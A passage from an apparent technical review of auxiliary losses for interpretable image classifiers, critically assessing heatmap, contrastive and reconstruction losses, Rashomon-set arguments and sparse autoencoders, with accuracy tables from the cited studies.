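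The target for the explanation often comes from human annotations. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses boxes drawn around objects. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) uses regions that experts marked on medical images, and reports more focused heatmaps with similar validation accuracy. Annotating images is laborious, so some researchers derive the target from the images themselves.

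### The input image as the target

In *You've Got the Wrong Outfit*, Ignesti, Martinelli and Moroni use each image as the target for its own heatmap. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so they reason that a good classifier's heatmap should look like the digit.

The last convolutional layer of their small network produces a 7 by 7 grid of activations, which Grad-CAM turns into a heatmap of the same size. They enlarge the heatmap to the image's size by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth transitions between the values. They then compute the pair loss from the Euclidean distance between the enlarged heatmap and the image, and add it to cross-entropy with equal weight. Each original heatmap value covers 4 by 4 pixels, so even the best match is a blurred copy of the digit.

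The pair loss also requires a label marking each pair as similar or dissimilar. Each heatmap is paired with its own image, and the paper does not explain where dissimilar pairs would come from. It describes the loss as using the image's true label, which runs from 0 to 9, but the formula requires a 0 or a 1. If every pair counts as similar, the loss is half the squared distance and works like a reconstruction loss, with the heatmap in place of a decoder's output.

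Over six random seeds, networks trained with the heatmap loss classified 98.0% to 98.6% of the test digits correctly. With cross-entropy alone, five networks scored between 99.1% and 99.3%, and the sixth scored 98.1%. On average, the heatmap loss raised the number of mistakes from 101 to 156 per 10,000 digits.

The loss also raised the number of correct predictions made with low confidence from about 42 to 113, although the paper gives no threshold for "low". Lower confidence would be an advantage if it occurred mainly on ambiguous digits, but Ignesti and colleagues did not check this. They consider the drop in accuracy minor because the new heatmaps look more like the digits. But the loss trains the heatmaps to look like the digits, so the resemblance is not independent evidence of better reasoning.

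The paper's table and text contradict each other on Fashion-MNIST. The table lists 91.0% test accuracy with the heatmap loss and 80.5% without it, but the text describes the loss as ineffective on this dataset and reports that training with it stopped after about five epochs, compared with 14 for cross-entropy alone. The table also lists 5 hours of training for the networks with 80.5% accuracy and 20 hours for the others, so its two row labels are probably swapped. Changing the learning rate and optimiser raised accuracy with the heatmap loss by about 10 points to roughly 89%, which also fits a starting point near 80%.

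### The class average as the target

In Batch-CAM, Ignesti and colleagues replaced the individual image with the average of all images in its class. They call this average a prototype, although it is a fixed image rather than a learned latent vector. They also dropped the pair loss and tried three other measures of mismatch: absolute differences (L1), squared differences (L2) and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure.

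One version compares each image's heatmap with its class average. The other, which gives the method its name, averages the activations and gradients over all images of a class in the batch, then computes a single heatmap from these averages. The second version is looser, because individual heatmaps can be wrong in different ways while their average looks right.

They trained three networks on 28 by 28 images, apparently once per setting:

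| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy only | Per image: L1 | Per image: L2 | Per image: SSIM | Batch: L1 | Batch: L2 | Batch: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.92% | 98.75% | 98.95% | 98.89% | 99.00% | 98.87% | 98.72% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.61% | 99.57% | 99.61% | 99.58% | 99.49% | 99.65% | 99.57% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, MNIST | 99.71% | 99.47% | 99.63% | 99.66% | 99.72% | 99.68% | 99.70% |
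| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | 91.14% | 90.85% | 90.99% | 90.91% | 91.32% | 91.26% | 90.94% |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 94.82% | 94.81% | 94.72% | 94.98% | 94.76% | 94.99% | 94.87% |
| ConvNeXt-V2, Fashion-MNIST | 94.79% | 94.43% | 94.77% | 94.52% | 94.59% | 94.36% | 94.45% |

The batch version improved accuracy in only 7 of 18 cases, although Ignesti and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently. The per-image version improved it in 2 of 18. The largest gain was 0.18 percentage points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.29 points at that accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, ConvNeXt-V2 did worse with each of the six losses, by up to 0.43 points. The heatmap loss therefore does little harm to accuracy on these easy datasets, but there is no good evidence that it helps.

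At this image size, the two larger networks produce heatmaps of only 3 by 3 values, too coarse to show the shape of a digit. Ignesti and colleagues therefore retrained them on images enlarged to 112 by 112 pixels. Accuracy reached 99.7% on digits and 95.0% on clothing, but they report no cross-entropy baseline at that size.

They also use the heatmaps to diagnose mistakes. The average heatmap for misclassified ankle boots highlights the lower part of the shoe and not the ankle, and they take this as the reason boots are classified as sneakers. However, their algorithm computes the heatmap for the predicted class, and training has pushed heatmaps for "sneaker" towards the average sneaker. A boot classified as "sneaker" could therefore get a sneaker-shaped heatmap whatever caused the mistake.

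### Another view of the same image as the target

Pillai et al. (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, argue that an image can have several valid heatmaps, since a network can recognise a dog by its face, fur or tail. They require only that the heatmap move with the image. If cropping and flipping a photograph moves the dog to the left, the highlighted region should move left too.

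One method computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for each photograph and applies a random crop, change of scale or flip to the heatmap. It then applies the same change to the photograph and computes a second heatmap for the same class. A contrastive loss trains the network to make these two heatmaps similar and to make the first differ from the heatmaps of other photographs in the batch. The loss has the same softmax form as the supervised contrastive loss, but it compares heatmaps and needs no labels. Training a ResNet-50 this way took about 100 hours, compared with 70 for cross-entropy alone.

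| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy only | With the heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.60% |
| Share of the Grad-CAM heatmap inside the object's box | 54.77% | 71.75% |
| The same share with a different heatmap method | 74.78% | 75.50% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.486 | 0.522 |
| Accuracy on 200 bird species | 80.09% | 81.49% |
| Accuracy on aircraft models | 83.65% | 85.72% |

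The insertion score, which measures how quickly the classifier's output rises as pixels are added in the order given by the heatmap, improved. This is some evidence of greater faithfulness, although comparing two networks this way has the same problems as pixel flipping. The heatmaps also improved on photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the share inside the box rose from 51.7% to 74.2%, while accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

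The gain was 0.7 points with the second heatmap method, compared with 17 for Grad-CAM. If the classifier had come to rely less on the background and more on the object, both methods should have shown it clearly. The second method started from a higher share, but that share could still have risen by 25 points.

Without the other photographs in the batch, the share of the heatmap inside the box fell to 39.8%, because a heatmap spread evenly over the whole image is also consistent between views. Even with them, the contrastive loss doesn't favour the object over a background that moves with it. If a gull and a lake shift together, a heatmap on the lake is just as consistent as one on the gull. Pillai and colleagues show failures of this kind, including a car classifier whose heatmap highlights a Mercedes logo on a building instead of the car.

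### Whether the target marks the right evidence

The case for training on heatmaps has three premises: the target marks the right evidence, the heatmap shows what the classifier uses, and making the heatmap match the target leads the classifier to use the right evidence.

The target can be wrong even for a digit on a plain background. A handwritten 6 may differ from a 5 only in the stroke that closes the lower loop. Suppose the 6 has 120 white pixels, 20 of them in that stroke. A heatmap that highlights only the stroke would explain well why the digit is a 6 rather than a 5, but it differs from the image at the other 100 white pixels, so its squared distance is 100 and its pair loss is 50. A heatmap that highlights the whole digit has a loss of zero.

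The 5 is harder still, because the gap where a 6 would have ink is what distinguishes the two digits. The gap is black, so the target there is zero, and the loss penalises any heatmap that highlights it. Averaging all the 5s doesn't help, because the average is also dark in the gap and, like any picture of a single class, can't show which of its parts distinguish that class from another.

The premise is more plausible when the aim is only to keep the classifier away from a known distraction. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to identify wrong evidence than right evidence (*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, 2022). They added a grey square to a corner of each Fashion-MNIST image. Its shade revealed the class in training but was random in the test, which reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 58.3%. A loss that rewarded highlighting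 the garment in Grad-CAM heatmaps left accuracy at 58.2%, while one that penalised highlighting the square raised it to 78.6%.

### Whether the heatmap shows what the classifier uses

Pillai and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows how it can fail. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at two grid positions, and the classifier gives the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. Only the first position contributes to the score, but Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and highlights both equally.

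ResNets avoid this problem at the last convolutional layer because they average its activations over the grid and pass the averages to a single linear layer. The small network in the two papers by Ignesti and colleagues does not avoid it, so its heatmaps may highlight parts of a digit that have no effect on the score.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, measured how strongly Grad-CAM highlights a part of the image that the network cannot use. They permanently cut the connections that would carry information from the bottom 24% of the image to the network's output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. On test pictures with one animal above another, the Grad-CAM values in the unused strip had about 22% of the magnitude of the whole heatmap.

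Different heatmap methods can also disagree after training. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) penalised the gradients at the grey square in a version of MNIST, which restored accuracy to 98.8%, the same as without squares. Grad-CAM still highlighted 13% of the square's area, and LIME, which estimates importance by hiding patches of the image, highlighted 32%. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the classifier still relied on the square, but since accuracy was fully restored, the heatmaps may well be wrong.

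The choice of heatmap method also affects the results of training. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad raised accuracy on one set of unfamiliar photographs from 39.0% to 44.5%. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

### Whether matching them changes the classifier

Even a heatmap that is accurate before training can become misleading when a loss acts on it. *CAM-loss* (2021) compares a class's heatmap with a class-independent map of all activations. The two would match if the class gave every channel the same weight, even if the encoder had not improved. The method therefore trains the class weights on cross-entropy alone, to prevent what the paper calls an "illusory decline" in the loss.

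The grey-square experiments show that a classifier's heatmaps and behaviour can change independently. On Fashion-MNIST, rewarding the classifier when Grad-CAM highlighted the garment reduced the share of the square that was highlighted from 34.8% to 27.8%, but did not improve accuracy. On MNIST, the same method raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, although the share of the square that was highlighted rose from 38.7% to 46.8%.

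In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this premise more systematically. They pasted Fashion-MNIST garments onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added a shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image). The shortcut matched the class in up to 95% of the training images but was random in the test images.

Losses on the heatmap raised the share of the heatmap that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised test accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on additional copies of the garments with the background blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the heatmaps less than the losses did. This training worked less well against the tint, which also covers the garment.

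The weak effect of the heatmap losses may arise partly because Dembinsky and colleagues scale every heatmap to a fixed total. A network can then reduce the loss by becoming more sensitive to the garment without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. A penalty on unscaled gradients at the shortcut cannot be reduced this way, but applying it requires knowing where the shortcut is. In the 2022 comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, such a penalty raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with grey squares to 89.4%, slightly above the result without squares.

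In medical imaging, too, a classifier's heatmaps can improve while its predictions remain poor. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays where the viewing angle was correlated with the disease, then reversed the correlation in the test. An ordinary classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Penalising gradients outside the regions marked by experts gave the best overlap between heatmaps and those regions, but raised the area under the curve only to 0.49.

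The best result, 0.68, came from a loss that penalised differences between the latent vectors of an X-ray and a copy with the pixels outside the marked regions shuffled. The overlap between heatmaps and marked regions fell from 0.10 to 0.08. When the viewing angle was not correlated with the disease, the same loss reduced the area from 0.76 to 0.60.

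## The cost in accuracy

An added loss can lower accuracy by moving the encoder away from the latent space that is best for classification. How far accuracy drops depends largely on the capacity of the latent space and on whether the information the loss preserves also helps predict the label.

### An image with two features

Suppose an image has only two independent features. The brightness of the lake, a, follows a bell curve around zero with a variance of 9. The shape of the bill, b, is +1 for a gull and −1 for a tern, so it is also the label. Its variance is 1.

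A linear encoder has to describe this image with a single number:

z = a cos t + b sin t

At an angle t of 0° it keeps only the lake, and at 90° only the bill. The decoder redraws the image as the point at distance z along the encoder's direction, and the classifier answers "gull" when z is positive. The expected squared error and the accuracy are then

error = 1 + 8 sin² t

accuracy = Φ(tan t / 3)

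where Φ is the normal distribution function. A decoder that can scale the two features separately does better at intermediate angles, with an error of 9 / (9 − 8 sin² t):

| Angle | Error, decoder tied to the encoder's direction | Error, free linear decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 45° | 5 | 1.8 | 63% |
| 70° | 8.1 | 4.6 | 82% |
| 80° | 8.8 | 7.3 | 97% |
| 90° | 9 | 9 | 100% |

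With either decoder, the best encoder for reconstruction classifies no better than a coin toss, because the lake varies more than the bill.

The conflict disappears with two latent numbers, because the encoder can store a in one and b in the other, giving zero reconstruction error and 100% accuracy. A nonlinear encoder could achieve the same result with one number by mapping the lake's brightness to the range from 0 to 1 for gulls and from −1 to 0 for terns. The sign would then give the label, and the magnitude would give the lake's brightness. The two tasks compete for capacity, so either a larger latent space or a more flexible network can reduce the conflict.

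The conflict also requires the large feature to be uninformative about the label. In handwritten digits, the strokes account for nearly all the variation between images and also determine the class, so an encoder that keeps the strokes helps with both reconstruction and classification.

### One encoder for two tasks

Rathjens and Wiskott (2024), in *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, measured this competition in real networks. They were testing whether reconstructing an image and classifying it help each other, as designers of networks inspired by predictive coding often assume. Predictive coding is a theory in which each area of the brain predicts the activity of the area before it.

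Their model has one encoder, whose latent vector goes to both a decoder and a classifier. The decoder trains only on the mean squared error and the classifier only on cross-entropy, while the encoder trains on a mixture:

L = λ L_rec + (1 − λ) L_class

The experiments used 12 values of λ from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 the encoder is trained only to classify, as in an ordinary classifier, and the decoder has to reconstruct images from the resulting features. At λ = 1 the encoder is trained only for reconstruction, as in a plain autoencoder, and the classifier has to use those features. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks were trained only on the first two. With five to ten runs per setting, this came to about 10,000 trained models.

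Accuracy was highest at λ = 0 and reconstruction was best at λ = 1. In between, increasing the weight on reconstruction lowered accuracy and improved the reconstructed images, with only slight departures from this pattern. Neither task gained from the other. Reconstruction worsened fairly evenly as λ fell, while accuracy dropped sharply only as λ approached 1. A value of 0.9 gave reasonable results on both tasks.

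Part of this shape follows from the scale of the losses. Dividing the mixture by 1 − λ gives L_class + a L_rec, with a = λ/(1 − λ). If training finds the minimum of this sum, the classification loss can exceed its lowest possible value by at most a times the improvement in reconstruction, since otherwise the pure classifier would have a lower total. Rathjens and Wiskott plot their main reconstruction errors on a scale from 0.01 to 0.10, so the improvement is at most about 0.09:

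| λ | a | Largest possible rise in classification loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 8.9 |

Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so at λ = 0.99 the bound does not rule out a classifier that does no better than chance. The bound also applies only to the training loss and assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, which it does not in practice. Still, it shows why a small reconstruction weight is fairly safe and why "90% reconstruction" is less extreme than it sounds.

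### Stars and clouds

To see what the encoder was doing, Rathjens and Wiskott trained fully connected networks with three latent dimensions and plotted the latent vectors. At λ = 0, each class formed a nearly straight line from a common centre, and together the classes looked like a star. At λ = 0.2, the star remained, with more scatter around its lines. At λ = 1, the lines were gone, and each class was a cloud that overlapped with others.

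The star probably forms because each class's score is an inner product, which depends on how far the latent vector extends in that class's direction. Once the vector points the right way, making it longer raises the probability of the correct class and lowers the cross-entropy. Images of one class therefore spread out along a line according to the classifier's confidence, and their latent vectors retain little other information about them.

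The decoded pictures fit this account. At λ = 0, the decoder produced much the same picture for every 7. At λ = 0.2, the pictures mixed this standard 7 with some details of the original, and at λ = 1 they reproduced most details correctly. For nearest-example explanations, a star has the same drawback as tight contrastive clusters, because the nearest image usually has the right label but may not look similar. The nearest image in a cloud is more likely to look similar, but also more likely to have the wrong label.

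### More room, less conflict

Classification needs few latent dimensions on these datasets. The fully connected networks with λ = 0 were at or near their best accuracy with only four, while reconstruction kept improving up to 512. As the latent space grew, every encoder with λ below 1 matched or nearly matched the pure classifier's accuracy. The pure autoencoder did not, so even a little label information made a large difference.

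Larger networks also lost less accuracy. With 16 latent numbers on MNIST, the smallest network's accuracy fell substantially once λ reached about 0.6, while the largest network's fell only slightly, and only when λ was close to 1. Latent size and network size are not fully independent here, because a larger latent space also adds parameters to the adjacent layers.

Rathjens and Wiskott also tried to make the pure autoencoder more useful by hiding 66% of the image from a vision transformer and training it to fill in the hidden part. This raised accuracy but worsened reconstruction. Setting λ to 0.99 without hiding anything gave better accuracy and reconstruction than hiding part of the image.

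The main limitation is that all three datasets have ten classes and tiny images. Telling apart 200 bird species presumably takes more latent dimensions than telling apart ten digits, so the competition could persist in latent spaces that were large enough to avoid it here.

### Better pictures without better classification

In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) tested larger autoencoders on chest X-rays, skin lesions, CT scans and heart ultrasound. They kept five kinds of trained autoencoder fixed and trained classifiers on the original images, the latent vectors and the decoded images.

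Classifiers did about as well on decoded images as on originals, so the latent vectors still held the diagnostic information. But classifiers trained directly on the latent vectors did worse for all five autoencoders on all four datasets. On skin lesions, the gap was 18 to 28 points of balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that rare diseases count as much as common ones.

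Training one of the autoencoders further on medical images raised the average quality of its reconstructions from 29.9 to 38.9 decibels, which corresponds to roughly an eightfold drop in squared error. But balanced accuracy from the latent vectors rose only from 0.370 to 0.374.

Some of the gap may come from the classifiers. The image classifiers were pretrained on photographs, and such pretraining probably helps less on latent vectors, which don't look like photographs. Dombrowski and colleagues also tuned the latent classifiers extensively and trained them to imitate an image classifier, but a gap of 4 to 11 points remained for the autoencoder they studied most closely.

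These autoencoders weren't trained on images and labels jointly, so the study corresponds to λ = 1 and can't show what a joint loss would do. It does show that sharp reconstructions are poor evidence that a latent space suits a classifier. A good classifier of latent vectors exists, since decoding a vector and classifying the resulting picture works well, but training directly on the latent vectors didn't produce one as good.

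### Reconstruction as a regulariser

Other researchers have found that a reconstruction loss raises accuracy. They usually describe it as a regulariser, an addition to training that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

*Supervised autoencoders* (Le, Patterson and White, 2018) proves that a linear network is stable when it predicts the label and reconstructs the input from the same latent vector. Under the paper's assumptions, replacing one of n training examples changes the loss on a new example by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Stable training methods have similar losses on training data and new data. The usual way to get this guarantee is to penalise large weights, which biases the network towards small ones. Reconstruction avoids this bias. Le and colleagues also expect a latent vector that can reconstruct the input to be good for predicting the label.

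The two-feature example shows how that expectation can fail. An encoder trained mainly to reconstruct will encode the lake almost regardless of which images it trains on. This makes it very stable, but its accuracy is 50% on both training and new images. Stability limits the gap between the two accuracies but does not make either one high.

Le and colleagues compared networks with and without the reconstruction loss over 20 random splits of the data. On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units classified 98.0% of test images correctly with the loss and 97.3% without it. On CIFAR-10, networks with a small hidden layer did worse with the loss, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the loss "never harms performance". Accuracy with the loss caught up once the hidden layer was about half the size of the input, and was about two points higher in the largest networks.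 One would expect this pattern if reconstruction and classification compete for the network's capacity.

The CIFAR-10 baselines were also weak. The networks with one hidden layer took greyscale images as input and stayed below 50% accuracy. A deeper network on colour images did better. But in the published NIPS reviews of *Supervised autoencoders* (2018), one reviewer listed ordinary networks with 77% to 92% accuracy, all of which the reviewer called much higher than the paper's results. Another reviewer said that reconstruction losses sometimes harm performance or need extensive tuning, and that researchers rarely document such cases. If so, published results make the loss look more helpful than it is.

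Le and colleagues' deeper network did best when reconstruction had 100 times the weight of the prediction loss, but a similar ratio reduced accuracy in Rathjens and Wiskott's experiments. The losses may have been on different scales, and the two studies also took different precautions against overfitting. Rathjens and Wiskott kept each model's best epoch, whereas Le and colleagues deliberately did not stop training early. Reconstruction may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting that early stopping would also have prevented. However, its advantage remained when Le and colleagues tested dropout, another common regulariser.

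Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) report a stronger result in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*. They attached a decoder to a trained VGG-16, a leading network at the time, and continued training on ImageNet with both losses. The error rate on single crops of the validation images fell from 29.05% to 27.39%. Continuing to train without the decoder made no significant difference, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

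The error on training images also fell, from 17.43% to 15.67%. A regulariser would normally leave it unchanged or raise it, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decoder mainly helped the network find a better solution. VGG-16 is deep but lacks batch normalisation and shortcut connections, two later inventions that make deep networks easier to train. Networks that have them may benefit less from a decoder. The decoder also started from a very large latent space, a grid of about 25,000 numbers, so the two losses were unlikely to conflict.

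Belulkar, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Unsupervised Regularization for Image Classification*, tested the idea again on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network with batch normalisation. On clean images the reconstruction loss gave no real gain, and accuracy showed no clear relationship with the loss weight. A regulariser should be most useful when labels are scarce, so they also removed the labels from 50% to 95% of the training images and used those images for reconstruction only. Networks trained with and without the reconstruction loss still had similar accuracy. The reconstruction loss helped consistently only on noisy test images.

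Reconstruction therefore seems to help networks that overfit or are hard to train, and to make little difference to well-trained networks with plenty of latent capacity, but it harms networks with little latent capacity.

### Easy datasets and weak baselines

The table compares results for single methods, including ones that use contrastive and heatmap losses. The last column gives the relative change in the number of mistakes, which is easier to compare across datasets than the change in accuracy.

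| Study | Added to the classifier | Dataset | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Prototypes and decoder | MNIST | 99.23% | 99.22% | +1% |
| Ignesti and colleagues | Heatmap loss | MNIST | 98.99% | 98.44% | +54% |
| Gautam and colleagues | Prototypes and decoder | CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 84.6% | −4% |
| Geißler and colleagues | Distance-based loss | CIFAR-10 | 85.88% | 88.44% | −18% |
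| Khosla and colleagues | Contrastive loss | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.0% | −20% |
| Arrighi and colleagues | Contrastive loss | CIFAR-10 | 95.32% | 94.83% | +10% |
| Kim and Ha | Reconstruction loss | CIFAR-10 | 96.67% | 96.69% | −1% |
| Arrighi and colleagues | Contrastive loss | ImageNet-S50 | 89.17% | 85.85% | +31% |
| Pillai and colleagues | Heatmap loss | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.60% | +6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reconstruction loss | ImageNet | 70.95% | 72.61% | −6% |

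Tests on MNIST can detect a large drop in accuracy, like the one the heatmap loss caused, but not a small one. At 99.2% accuracy, a test on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, or nine images. A loss that caused 10% more mistakes would add only about eight, which could easily go unnoticed.

Two of the studies that found no drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, by Gautam and colleagues and by Geißler and colleagues, used weak baselines with around 85% accuracy, so they could have missed a drop that would appear in a stronger network.

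Weak baselines don't explain every favourable result, though. Khosla and colleagues, and Kim and Ha, had baselines of 95% or more on CIFAR-10 and found no drop in accuracy. On the larger ImageNet photographs, one loss raised accuracy and two lowered it, but these were three different kinds of loss in different training procedures. The evidence supports the claim that reconstruction lowers accuracy little or not at all on small images when the latent space is large. It doesn't support a general claim about harder images, and the contrastive results depend so much on the training procedure that they don't show whether contrastive losses raise or lower accuracy.

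### Rudin's argument from many good models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score, calculated from more than 130 inputs, that American courts use to predict rearrest. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

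Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best achievable. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who called the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model, which can be used with very little loss of accuracy.

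The argument holds for image classifiers only if the set is large, the simple models in it are interpretable, and training can find them.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisier datasets lead to a larger share of good models. Noise worsens results on new data, so analysts switch to a simpler family of models, and a larger fraction of that family performs about equally well. This work concerns tabular data from fields such as criminal justice and lending, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes.

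Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the correct label is certain. Her theory therefore gives the least support in work on photographs, where researchers use reconstruction and contrastive losses most. Medical images may be an exception, because a single X-ray can leave the diagnosis uncertain.

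The set can also be large because a task is easy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that MNIST has little noise, yet almost any method does well on it. This is another reason not to generalise from results on digits. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, trying many kinds of algorithm to see whether they perform about equally well. CIFAR-10 seems to fail this test. Le and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer stayed below 50% accuracy, although on grey images, while a ResNet-18 exceeds 95%.

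*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that vision networks have Rashomon sets, because some interpretable networks have matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones. These results are direct evidence, but only for the networks and datasets tested. In Gautam and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, ProtoPNet was 16 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, made the first attempt to compute such a set for vision. They kept a ProtoPNet's encoder and prototypes fixed and varied only the weights w that connect each prototype to its class. Near the best weights w\*, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the good models fill an ellipsoid:

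½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*) ≤ θ − L(w\*)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L at w\*, and θ is the highest acceptable loss. To remove a prototype, they look for a point in the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. On photographs of birds, cars and dogs, they removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes this way, and test accuracy held steady. In one model, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

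Many equally accurate models therefore exist even for photographs, at least when only the last layer varies. These models all share one encoder, so the experiment doesn't show that an encoder with a more readable latent space can be as accurate. Donnelly and colleagues say the full set, in which the encoder also varies, is intractable to compute. Their result also means that two equally accurate models can use different prototypes to explain the same label, which is awkward for explanations.

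**Whether simple models are interpretable.** *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set of models must contain simpler ones. Roughly, the set contains a simpler model if it includes a whole neighbourhood around a complex model and a simpler family has a member in every neighbourhood of that size. "Simpler" here could mean a polynomial of lower degree, whereas for tables of data Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card.

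Rudin wrote in 2018 that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and that using few pixels makes no sense as one. The theorem doesn't apply to networks with a decoder or prototypes, because they are not simpler functions than ordinary classifiers and often have more parameters. The claim that such networks can match ordinary ones in accuracy therefore has to be supported by experiments.

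Rudin warned in 2018 that interpretable models may be hard to find through optimisation, and that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. This problem can be large. An accurate version of Dombrowski and colleagues' latent classifier existed, but extensive tuning failed to match its accuracy.

Rudin also argues, independently of the Rashomon set, that interpretability can improve accuracy. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. The larger gains came when engineers could read the model, spot mistakes in the data and help correct them. A comparison on one fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit. Explanations could bring the same benefit to image classification, for example by showing that an X-ray classifier relies on a printed label, but only if they are faithful to the model.

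### When an added loss would find such a model

With a very small weight, an auxiliary loss mainly affects the choice among encoders that classify almost equally well, favouring the one with the lowest auxiliary loss. By the earlier bound, if the pure classifier's reconstruction error is 0.10 and the weight a is 0.1, the classification loss rises by at most 0.01 at the optimum. A rise of 0.01 would lower a probability of 0.90 for the correct class to about 0.89.

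A small weight on the added loss can produce a useful model only if one exists among the accurate classifiers. For reconstruction, this depends on spare capacity in the latent space. Arrighi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has at least 502 latent directions that don't affect its scores. An encoder could store image details there without changing the classification, provided that its earlier layers can compute both those details and the features needed for classification. A developer could therefore enlarge the latent space first, then raise the weight until accuracy on validation images falls by more than an agreed amount. The developer should measure that fall against the best ordinary classifier available, not against the same network at a weight of zero.

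Shrinking the 502 unused directions would bring images of the same class closer together without changing any prediction. A contrastive loss may do much more than this, but tighter clusters with no loss of accuracy could reflect little more than a change of scale.

The auxiliary loss must also measure something that makes the classifier easier to understand, and a small drop in accuracy can be a sign that it doesn't. In the two-feature example, an encoder with two latent numbers reconstructs and classifies perfectly, but the classifier uses only the bill, while 90% of the variation in the decoder's pictures comes from the lake.

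## Sparse autoencoders on a classifier's features

The losses described so far all change the classifier, so any harm they do can show up in its accuracy. A sparse autoencoder is instead used to explain a classifier that has already been trained and stays fixed. It reconstructs the classifier's activations rather than the image's pixels.

A single number in a latent vector often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features. It has many more units than the latent vector has numbers, but only a few are active for any one input. Ideally, each unit responds to a single feature.

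### The loss and its sparsity term

*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the simplest version. For an activation vector x,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative values to zero, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the units' activations, and λ sets the weight of this sparsity term. The decoder has a direction d_j in the latent space for each unit j. It multiplies each direction by the unit's activation z_j and adds the results to produce an activation vector rather than an image.

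The sparsity term turns most units off, but it also shrinks the activations of those that stay on. Suppose x is one unit's direction, with length 1. A perfect reconstruction needs that unit's activation z to be 1, but the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input.

### Reading and testing the units of an aircraft classifier

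In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt network to sort photographs into 70 aircraft families. The network reached 92.2% test accuracy, and Sharma then froze it. Its last feature stage produces a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with 768 numbers. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on these vectors, treating each grid position as a separate example.

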